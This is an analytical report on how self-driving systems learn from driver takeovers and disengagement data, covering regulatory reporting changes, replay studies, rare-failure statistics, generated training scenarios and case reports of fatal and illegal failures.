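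Cars use reminders to try to keep drivers attentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to Autopilot's reminders over a month. Drivers adapt to such systems, for example by learning to nudge the steering wheel if that counts as proof of attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that some people managed to do other things while still meeting the system's attention requirements.

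*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, based on 290 takeovers in uncritical situations, found that drivers' glances away from the road were longer while Autopilot was on.

These studies show what happens as people get used to a system that stays roughly the same, but they didn't compare worse software with better. It is reasonable to expect better software to have the same effect, since in both cases the driver goes longer without an unpleasant surprise, but the evidence is indirect. Niedermeyer quotes Elon Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, who have become complacent.

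### Unnecessary, late and missing labels

Several of the training methods described earlier try to filter out unnecessary takeovers. The driver studies suggest this is worth doing, because perhaps half or more of the takeovers in a consumer fleet have little to do with an error. They also suggest that anticipatory takeovers will be hard to filter, because the driver saw a real difficulty that the policy might have handled.

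When drivers take over late, researchers have to decide how much of the preceding drive to treat as bad. The robot method Sirius discards only about two seconds before each intervention. If a driver needs four seconds to notice a problem and act, the first two seconds of the mistake fall outside that window, and the method would copy them as normal driving. Ren and colleagues' six-second window covers most reactions in the reviews, but it also includes some driving that was fine.

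Missed takeovers do the most harm in methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval. Suppose a policy makes 100 noticeable mistakes. If the driver catches 95, the log contains five mistakes marked as acceptable. If the driver has relaxed and catches only 80, it contains 20. A reader can't tell from the log alone which driver produced it.

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would let developers give less weight to the absence of a takeover when the driver was looking at a phone. It wouldn't help when the driver was watching the road but missed the problem.

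### What California counted

California published the best-known disengagement figures. From 2014, companies testing autonomous cars on the state's public roads had to report every year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The last full set of figures before the rules changed covers December 2024 to November 2025. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that period.

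Newspapers and investors often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. The DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Each report describes one company's testing, including where it took place and under what conditions. With the same software, a company that tests in dense city traffic will usually have more disengagements than one that tests in a quiet suburb. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt will also look worse than one that tells them to wait until they see danger.

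The definition also left room for judgment. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode after the technology had failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. In a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the people in or around the car. Someone therefore had to decide whether safety had required each takeover. If a driver braked for a cyclist whom the car would probably have avoided, two honest companies could report the event differently.

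The figures left out large parts of the industry's driving. Companies didn't have to report simulations, tests in other states or on private roads, or commercial service under a deployment permit. Waymo, which holds such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly's paper. Companies also didn't have to report systems below Level 3, the lowest level at which drivers may do something else until the car alerts them to take over, so Tesla's supervised driver assistance was excluded. Of the 9 million test miles in the latest report, 4.192 million were driven with no safety driver in the car to take over.

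### What replaced the disengagement report

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. Companies now report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, miles traveled and more information on collisions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in.

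| New report | What counts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
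| Miles traveled | All automated driving | Testing and deployment |

For example, a car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared for half a second loses 3 meters per second, or about 7 miles per hour, and just meets the threshold for hard braking. The company must also report what kind of object the car was braking for. Unlike a disengagement, a hard-braking event depends on what the software did rather than on how nervous the test driver was. The Assembly's paper connects the measure to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

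The DMV used to learn about immobilizations only from social media and news reports, so it could easily miss them. In December 2025, for example, a large power outage in San Francisco switched off traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives two reasons for dropping disengagement reports. The old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, and the resulting data "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Industry commenters and others had also argued that companies were spending effort reporting events unrelated to safety. The DMV wanted data on system performance rather than on "conservative safety practices".

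This description of the old rule is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper, which mentions only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The difference supports the DMV's complaint, since a measure that people could read so differently was bound to produce uneven counts. Counting precautionary takeovers also gives companies a bad incentive, because the easiest way to lower the count is to tell safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

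The new definition also has a gap. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to follow another vehicle through a red light, as it has learned to do. Every component works, so the company may conclude that there was no malfunction and report nothing. The rule also covers degraded performance, so another company might report the same event. If the driver doesn't brake and a police officer sees the violation, the officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV.

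### Replaying a disengagement without the takeover

A disengagement count gives a takeover that prevented a crash the same weight as one that prevented nothing. Waymo tried to separate the two kinds in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, all but 65,000 of them with a trained operator at the wheel.

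The method takes the recording of a disengagement, removes the takeover, and lets the software continue driving in a simulator from the moment the operator stepped in. If the simulated car touches another road user or an object, the event counts as a contact that the operator may have prevented. The simulation has to estimate how other people would have reacted to the software's driving, because in the recording they reacted to the operator's.

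Waymo counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. With operators, the cars had about one contact per 340,000 miles. If every simulated contact had happened, the rate would have been about one per 130,000 miles, or 2.6 times as high. By this count, the operators prevented well over half of the contacts. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although eight were serious enough for an airbag to deploy in at least one vehicle. Nearly all of the 47 involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user.

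This is a better measure than a raw count because it estimates what the takeover changed. But as with Waymo's newer simulator, the estimate depends on how well the model predicts other people's reactions. If the simulated drivers brake slightly sooner than real ones would, the replay misses contacts that would have happened. Replays also start only where an operator intervened, so they leave out mistakes that the operators missed and that happened to end well.

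Contact is also a narrow standard. If the car would have run a red light at an empty junction, the replay ends without contact and the takeover looks unnecessary. A developer who used that result to filter training data would discard an example that could teach the car to obey the signal. Checking the replay for traffic violations as well would keep that example in the data.

### Three measures that can move apart

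California's disengagement reports do not cover Tesla's system, and the company does not publish its own intervention rate, so owners have tried to estimate it by logging their drives. In 2025, Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reported that, in this crowdsourced dataset, Full Self-Driving version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles between critical disengagements over about 40,000 miles, down from more than 500 miles for earlier releases of version 13.2.

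These averages correspond to roughly 117 and 100 critical disengagements. A difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance if every mile were alike. Electrek sees the drop as a regression in the software. A change in who took part could also explain it, because volunteers choose when to log a drive and decide for themselves what is critical. The figures are more than a year old and don't describe the current version.

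Electrek also reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has set a target for unsupervised driving, which is to go as far between critical interventions as human drivers go between collisions. The article gives that distance as 700,000 miles, and version 13.2.9 fell short of it by a factor of about 2,000. The comparison is harsh because it treats every critical disengagement as a collision. If only one in 50 would have ended in a collision, the software would have gone about 17,000 miles between collisions, short of the target by a factor of about 40. Nobody outside Tesla knows the right fraction, but a replay study like Waymo's would be one way to estimate it.

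Tesla also runs robotaxis without anyone supervising from the driver's seat. Tesla's AI chief said in July 2026 that they had driven 380,000 miles with no notable incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is a short distance for such a claim, since a human driver who averages one collision per 700,000 miles would have a 58% chance of driving that far without one. The claim also depends on which incidents Tesla considers notable.

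The third measure comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Carmakers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so a crash can count even if the driver had already taken over. A late takeover may therefore appear both in Tesla's training data and in the federal crash reports. Tesla reported 135 such crashes for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and a record 236 for July, including four fatal ones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*).

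Companies with fully automated cars also file crash reports. The Assembly's paper counts 927 in the twelve months before June 2026. Of the crashes these companies had reported since 2021, 218 involved injuries, mostly minor, and two were fatal. Comparing the 927 with Tesla's monthly totals is meaningless without knowing how many miles each fleet drove, and a report does not establish who caused the crash.

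A simple model shows how these measures can contradict one another. Let $E$ be the number of times per million miles that the policy would crash if nobody helped, $c$ the share of those crashes that the driver prevents by taking over, and $U$ the number of takeovers for all other reasons. Then

$$\text{takeovers}=cE+U,\qquad \text{supervised crashes}=(1-c)E,\qquad \text{unsupervised crashes}=E$$

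In an invented example, a new version of the software makes a fifth as many dangerous errors as the old one, but its drivers now pay less attention.

| Per million miles | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors ($E$) | 100 | 20 |
| Share that the driver catches ($c$) | 99% | 90% |
| Takeovers for other reasons ($U$) | 900 | 182 |
| All takeovers | 999 | 200 |
| Crashes with a supervising driver | 1 | 2 |
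| Crashes without supervision | 100 | 20 |

The software has improved fivefold and takeovers have fallen by 80%, yet crashes with a supervising driver have doubled. A regulator that looked only at crashes would conclude that the software had become worse, while a company tracking only takeovers would miss the increase in crashes. The new version would still crash ten times as often without supervision as with it, so neither figure would show whether the car was ready to drive alone.

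Takeovers can also fall while the software stays the same, because drivers stop taking over when they are merely nervous. In the old version, 901 of the 1,000 takeovers and errors in a million miles don't involve a prevented crash, so a change in drivers' habits can easily hide a change in $E$.

Tesla's reported crashes rose 75% between March and July 2026. More cars, more miles per car, less attentive drivers or worse software could each have contributed. Knowing the system's monthly mileage and the software version involved in each crash would help separate these explanations. Lambert found that, for the four fatal crashes in July, Tesla had redacted the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road.

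## Why rare failures are missing from intervention data

As a policy improves, most of its remaining failures are rare. A takeover log contains such a failure only if it happens and someone notices in time to take over. A larger fleet makes the failure more likely to occur, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to notice in time.

### From miles driven to recordings saved

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how little a clean record proves. If a failure never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level. When each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

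$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A car that completes 300 trips without a failure could therefore still fail on one trip in 100.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States have a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ miles, or 275 million, without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from their study. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide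 enough evidence.

Fleets have grown much larger since then, and Waymo's driverless cars have now passed 200 million miles. But a test that requires 275 million miles without a death is hard to pass, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing it. Each retraining also changes the policy, so miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

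Collecting training examples is easier than proving a failure rate, since a developer only needs some recordings of the failure. The expected number is

$$N = M\lambda c$$

where $M$ is the number of automated miles, $\lambda$ the number of failures per mile, and $c$ the recall, meaning the share of failures that a takeover or a trigger causes the car to save. Suppose a policy follows another car through a red light once in 10 million miles, and drivers and triggers together catch 5% of these cases. If each car drives 10,000 automated miles a year, the numbers are as follows.

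| Cars in the fleet | Failures a year | Recordings a year at 5% recall | Time for a 95% chance of at least one recording | Recordings a year at zero recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 600 years | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 years | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 22 days | 0 |

The largest fleet in the table is realistic, since *World Engine* (2026) puts the number of vehicles with Huawei's driving system at over one million. For failures that somebody notices, the table supports the argument in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* that widespread use would let the cars learn much faster. For failures that no person notices and no trigger detects, a larger fleet only produces more failures, and the developers get no recording of any of the thousand times a year that the million cars run a red light.

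Raising recall, the share of failures that are recorded, from 5% to 50% adds as many recordings as making the fleet ten times larger, without causing more failures. Recall is hard to measure because the saved clips don't show how many failures were missed. Cars that produced 50 clips of running red lights could have run 1,000 or 100,000. Reviewing randomly chosen drives works for common failures, but a million miles of random driving, about 33,000 hours at 30 miles per hour, would contain this failure only 0.1 times on average.

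The 5% are also unlikely to be typical. Drivers are more likely to brake at a busy junction, where running the light is obviously dangerous, than at an empty one at night. A policy trained on the resulting clips could learn to stop at red lights only when there is cross traffic.

### Why a few rare examples teach so little

Even when a rare failure is in the training data, a network may learn little from it. Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity" (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, 2024). Each training step computes an adjustment to the network's weights from every example in a batch, then applies the average. If very few examples concern safety, their contribution can be lost in the noise from the others.

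Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical, every push has size 1, and the pushes from routine examples point in random directions. Over a million examples, the routine pushes mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000$, while the critical example contributes 1. Over a trillion examples, the remainder grows to about a million, and the million critical examples would match it only if they all pushed the same way.

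Liu and Feng's theorem compares the variance of the average push when it includes all examples with the variance when only the critical ones count:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge 10^{\,r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}, \qquad r=-\log_{10}p$$

Here $p$ is the share of critical examples. If $p$ is one in a million, $r$ is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. The theorem assumes that routine examples contribute nothing on average and that critical examples do not change the policy more than routine ones do. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are still random. A deployed policy already handles routine driving, so routine examples should change it less, and the theorem probably overstates the problem for post-training.

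According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalances below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves imbalances above a million to 1. The imbalance also grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

One of their remedies is to train only on the critical events. Much of this selection has already been done in takeover logs. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warned that crashes alone may not be enough, because the learner also needs near misses in which the car avoided the crash, so that it can learn what works as well as what fails. Takeover logs contain plenty of near misses, but usually the driver avoided the crash rather than the car.

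Experiments don't support training on critical events alone. Gao and colleagues got their worst results when they trained only on takeovers, and *World Engine* mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones to train Huawei's system. The routine examples, which count as noise in the theorem, preserve the policy's existing skills.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* that more training data does not always produce a better driving policy. Their method is designed so that further training never makes the car drive worse than it would under its default policy. This limits the damage from learning on scarce data but can't supply the missing cases.

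Liu and Feng also suggest making models better at general reasoning, noting that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. They propose preventing critical situations as well, for example with roadside sensors that cover what the car can't see. Both approaches would reduce the need for recordings of rare events.

### The outcome that a takeover removes

When a driver takes over and brakes in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian, the data doesn't include the collision that the policy might have caused. Judging the policy from a log of successful takeovers therefore risks survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that came through safely.

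A method that treats the moments before a takeover as bad can partly correct for the missing failures, because the takeover marks the danger. A driving world model generates video of what a car's camera would show next, given the current image and a planned path. It learns from ordinary recordings, which usually have no such mark. If dangerous approaches in those recordings nearly always end well, the model can learn to generate video in which they end well.

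*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested this in November 2026. For each of 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents, the world models received one image from shortly before the collision and the path the filming car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. Each model then generated the next 25 frames, and people judged whether each video contained a collision.

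*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that when started half a second before impact, two existing models rarely generated a collision: Vista did so in only 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In most of the other videos, the filming car left the path it had been given, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one Vista video a crossing van vanished, and in one GEM video the car in front accelerated away.

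The researchers' own model, the neutral world model, generated a collision in 86% of the scenes. They had trained it on a roughly even mix of routine driving and clips from an accident dataset, most of which showed crashes.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions generated half a second before a real one (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions in safe clips from the accident dataset (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
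| False collisions in clips from nuScenes (100 clips) | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Correct choice before a dummy crossed the road (30 decisions) | 100% | Not tested | 90% |
| Correct choice once the dummy was crossing (30 decisions) | 30% | Not tested | 100% |

Testing the new model on 50 safe clips from the accident dataset shows whether it had simply learned that this kind of footage leads to crashes. It had not, since it raised false alarms in only four of the clips (8%) but raised alarms in 86% of real accidents. With so few clips, though, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

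If developers used such a model to search fleet recordings in which one moment in 10,000 leads to a collision, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real collision the model found.

For the braking test, a person drove a research van at low speed toward a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In each of six trials, the researchers chose five moments before the dummy started to cross and five after. For each moment, the world model generated one video of driving on and one of braking, and a reward function selected the better outcome. With Vista, it often selected driving on toward the crossing dummy, because the gap to the dummy stayed the same in Vista's videos. The neutral world model led to three mistakes, all of them braking slightly too early.

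Neither model controlled the van, and a choice counted as correct if it matched what the human driver had done. The 30 decisions in each row came from only six trials, so they were not independent. Six successes in six trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The accident videos were scored by eye, and it can be hard to tell a collision from a near miss in generated footage, but the gap between 12% and 86% is too large for a few misjudged videos to explain.

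The accident videos may not have caused the gap alone. The new model also had a training loss that gave extra weight to road users, and it was trained on footage from the same dataset as the test. Still, Yang, Chitta and colleagues likewise write in *ReSim* that world models developed only on expert driving struggle to represent hazardous behavior.

The neutral world model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short clip and uses a single front camera, so it can't yet choose actions in a moving car. It could be more useful on a developer's computers. If a simulator makes a van disappear just before impact, it rewards a policy trained in it for driving into the van's path. Replaying a disengagement in such a simulator could also make a necessary intervention look unnecessary.

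### When learning from mistakes is affordable

Retraining a policy after a failure is acceptable only if the failure itself is tolerable. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so serious harm can only build up over many decisions. Developers can then run a policy in new situations, record its mistakes and retrain it. It may perform badly for a while, but the harm is tolerable. The central problem becomes giving the policy the right objective rather than handling unfamiliar situations.

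A situation is high-stakes if a single decision can do unacceptable harm. Collecting data after failures occur is not enough in such situations, because the first failure may cause that harm. Christiano introduced the low-stakes case to study one part of the alignment problem separately, not to describe how AI systems are used.

The robot experiments could rely so heavily on trial and correction partly because folding laundry is low-stakes. Driving involves both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. If a car brakes too hard for speed bumps, developers can fix this after a few hundred complaints, but they can't wait for it to hit pedestrians before correcting the behavior that causes those collisions.

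An attentive driver makes some high-stakes errors tolerable by catching them before they do harm. Suppose developers need 20 recordings to fix an error that kills someone whenever nobody catches it. If drivers catch 95% of cases, about one person dies while the developers collect the recordings. Without supervision, 20 people die. Takeover training therefore depends on the driver for safety as well as for data, and waiting to collect recordings is least acceptable for errors that drivers rarely catch.

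But a collision in a simulator harms nobody. For high-stakes errors, developers therefore try to make the failures happen there first.

### Practicing on generated failures

Ren and colleagues leave "extremely rare corner cases" to future work on generated scenarios. *World Engine* already generates such scenarios from driving logs, as follows:

1. A policy learns from recorded driving in the usual way.
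2. The policy then drives through the recorded scenes in a simple simulator, where other traffic follows its recorded path. The system flags every scene in which the policy hits something or leaves the road.
3. The system reconstructs the flagged scenes in three dimensions, so the simulator can render camera images from new positions.
4. A traffic model varies how other road users behave, for example by making a car cut in earlier. One scene can yield hundreds of variations.
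5. The policy practices in these scenes by reinforcement learning.

The last step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R-\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward for safety, progress and comfort, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before post-training. The KL term measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old one's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away. This helps the policy keep its ordinary driving skills.

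Step 2 doesn't require anyone to have noticed the failure. A human driver may have handled the scene easily, so there was no takeover and perhaps no trigger, yet the policy crashes when it drives through the same scene. For these failures, searching the logs can raise recall well above what drivers achieve.

The researchers tested several kinds of post-training data on 288 difficult scenes from a public dataset. A four-second run succeeded if the car hit nothing and stayed on the road.

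| Post-training data | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 |
| Rare scenes as recorded | 73.35% | 51.86 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 |
| Practice without the traffic model | 77.96% | 56.74 |
| Full method | 88.89% | 47.66 |

Training on the rare recordings raised the open-loop score on rare scenes from 47.14 to 59.20 but did not raise the success rate. The policy also had to train on the consequences of its own actions. Synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method did, but the policy made much less progress.

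The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's system. In simulation, collisions with vehicles that cut in fell by 45.5% across 643 rare cases. In a separate set of 1,206 rare interactions, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by only 15.8%. *World Engine* acknowledges that its traffic model is weaker at representing pedestrians and cyclists, which may explain part of the difference.

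They also drove about 200 kilometers in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The retrained policy had no disengagements. The original policy had one, when another car began to merge and the policy tried to accelerate. The test is far too short to show that the gains carry over to real roads, though *World Engine* presents it as evidence that they do. By the rule of three, the retrained policy could still need a takeover as often as every 67 kilometers. If the two policies were equally good, a single disengagement would have a 50% chance of happening to the original one.

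### Whether generated scenes reveal unknown failures

Variations of recorded scenes can reveal combinations that nobody has thought of, but *World Engine* can only find types of failure already in its logs. If no car in the fleet has ever driven through a road layout, the system has no scene of it to reconstruct. The rendered images also get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path.

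The check in step 2 is also limited because, like Waymo's replays of disengagements, it would not flag a car that runs a red light at an empty junction or passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. The reward terms that *World Engine* names don't include obeying signals, so a policy that follows the car ahead through red lights could still do so after practice.

Accident footage from other people's cameras shows the kinds of crashes that a company's own drivers prevent, so it may include dangers the developers have never considered. But most of these accidents involved human drivers, who fall asleep or speed. The footage is less likely to include mistakes peculiar to a learned policy, such as braking because it mistakes a bicycle strapped to a car for a cyclist.

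A further approach is to search for dangerous traffic deliberately. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates

$$P\big(f(X)<\gamma\big)$$

where $X$ is a traffic situation drawn from a model of standard traffic, $f$ is a safety measure such as the shortest time-to-collision, and $\gamma$ is the limit below which the situation counts as dangerous. This avoids waiting for rare events on the road, but the answer is only as complete as the traffic model. A hazard that the model can't produce has a probability of zero.

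The paper uses a continuous safety measure because correct driving is hard to define. Its example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. A simple rule against running red lights would flag this as a failure, although it might be the best thing to do. Adding traffic law to an automatic check would catch more real failures, but people would still have to review some of the results.

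*SaFeR* (2026) makes another vehicle behave dangerously toward the car under test, but only allows movements that are probable under a learned traffic model. Without this restriction, a search for dangerous behavior can produce unrealistic attacks that no policy could survive. However, the restriction also makes the search less likely to find real behavior that was rare in the traffic model's training data.

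Training on generated dangerous scenes can also make a policy too cautious. *OnCue* (2026) creates scenes in which a road user emerges from behind an obstacle. After training that included them, one driving policy stopped in about 29 test runs, compared with 4 after training on logged scenes alone. When no hidden road user was present, it covered 41 meters in eight seconds instead of 53. Some extra caution near a blocked view is sensible, but if a policy slows down everywhere, impatient drivers will take over, and those takeovers would enter the next round of training data.

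To test whether a generator finds unknown failures, developers could take a policy known to follow other cars through red lights, remove every recording of a car running a red light from the logs, and see whether the generated scenes expose the problem. *World Engine* doesn't test for unknown failures in this way. It uses new scenes in its benchmark, but selects them for the same kinds of failure that its system can already detect.

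## Case reports of failures that corrections did not prevent

Some failures are documented in detail because someone died or a camera filmed the car breaking the law. Readers can use these records to trace a single failure and check whether anyone had noticed it before, whether the developers learned of it, and whether their fix kept it from happening again. Most of the records come from two federal agencies: NHTSA, which can order recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes.

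### A driver who had corrected the error before

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The car steered into the gore area, the paved triangle between the main lanes and a left exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's failure to respond. He had probably been distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot.

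Huang had told his wife and brother about the error. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020), his family told investigators that Autopilot had steered toward this spot "many times" on his way to work, and that he had to take control to stay in his lane.

The car's log supports the family's account, though it confirms fewer events. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) reports that investigators reviewed 15 days of driving data and found a similar event on February 27. Autopilot turned the steering wheel six degrees toward the gore area, and two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. The car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel. Claims Journal mentions another event at the same place four days before the crash. *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot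 Problems* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that the data showed Huang taking corrective action on earlier trips.

It is much less clear whether Tesla knew. Mountain View Voice's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) reports that Huang took the car to a service center two weeks before the crash because a navigation fault had disabled his cruise control. The service advisor could not reproduce the fault and did not remember whether Huang had mentioned the gore area. The NTSB's summary doesn't mention Tesla using his corrections.

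A trigger set off by hard braking or the end of automated driving would also have missed a correction like the one on February 27 if Autopilot stayed on while the wheel moved back by 1.3 degrees. Karpathy's patent, filed a year after the crash, describes a server that responds when several cars report an obstruction in the same place. That approach could work for an error that recurs at one highway exit, but only if the cars report it.

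On the last trip, Autopilot was on for almost 19 minutes without a break. The car detected no hands on the wheel for about a third of that time, and it issued two visual alerts and one audible one. In the final six seconds it detected no hands, and nobody braked or steered away.

Huang had caught this error before but missed it once. Even a driver who catches an error 95% of the time will probably miss it at least once in 14 occurrences. If a correction doesn't change the software, the driver has to make it again on the next trip.

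### A safety operator who took over too late

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over when necessary.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian but switched between other categories, such as vehicle and bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement with each switch. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, partly so that the operator could take over. The operator had spent much of the trip looking at a phone and began to steer less than a second before the impact.

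This log would be nearly useless as a correction, because the human acted too late to show how to avoid the pedestrian, and training on it could even do harm. Applied to this recording, Sirius, with its two-second cutoff, would have trained the policy to imitate about three seconds of driving toward a pedestrian whom the sensors had already detected.

After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software and reported that the new version, given the same sensor recording, would have started braking about four seconds before the original time of impact. Such a replay is a reasonable check that the known error is gone, but it tests the software on only one encounter with one pedestrian.

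### How an update made Waymo's cars pass school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that shows its stop signals while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so. The cars had no human driver to take over, so the evidence came from Waymo's own monitoring, news video and cameras that the Austin school district had mounted on its buses.

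In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a change in how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before the change. Afterward, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

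The cars slowed or stopped for the bus, so they had detected it, but they then competently did the wrong thing. This resembles goal misgeneralization, except that Waymo had deliberately built in the objective of not blocking buses, and an update to another part of the software made that objective take priority in the wrong situation.

The filing gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method, which most driverless cars receive by mid-September |
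| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such cases, find the cause and write a fix |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release the fix outside its normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

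The recall itself brought no new software. It was the formal report of a fix that Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier.

Waymo found the September 22 case through its monitoring, without a citation, but only later recognized it as the first case of this fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents already, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

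Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Few human test drivers would have encountered the fault, and a driver who did might not have needed to intervene, since no collisions occurred. The buses' cameras were better suited to detecting it because they filmed the moments when it could happen, whichever car was passing.

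The first car was repaired six weeks after the first known case. That is quick for finding a fault, fixing it and validating the change, but the other cars kept driving past school buses during those weeks.

### Whether the school-bus fix held

The school district soon concluded that Waymo's software updates had not stopped the violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated November 20, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after November 5, when Waymo told the district that the updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

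Those five are weaker evidence than the district suggests, because some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. Later cases are harder to explain that way. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation as of December 1, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports a total of 24 violations by mid-January. That is five more since the letter, in roughly five school weeks. The drop from 1.5 violations a week to one could easily be chance.

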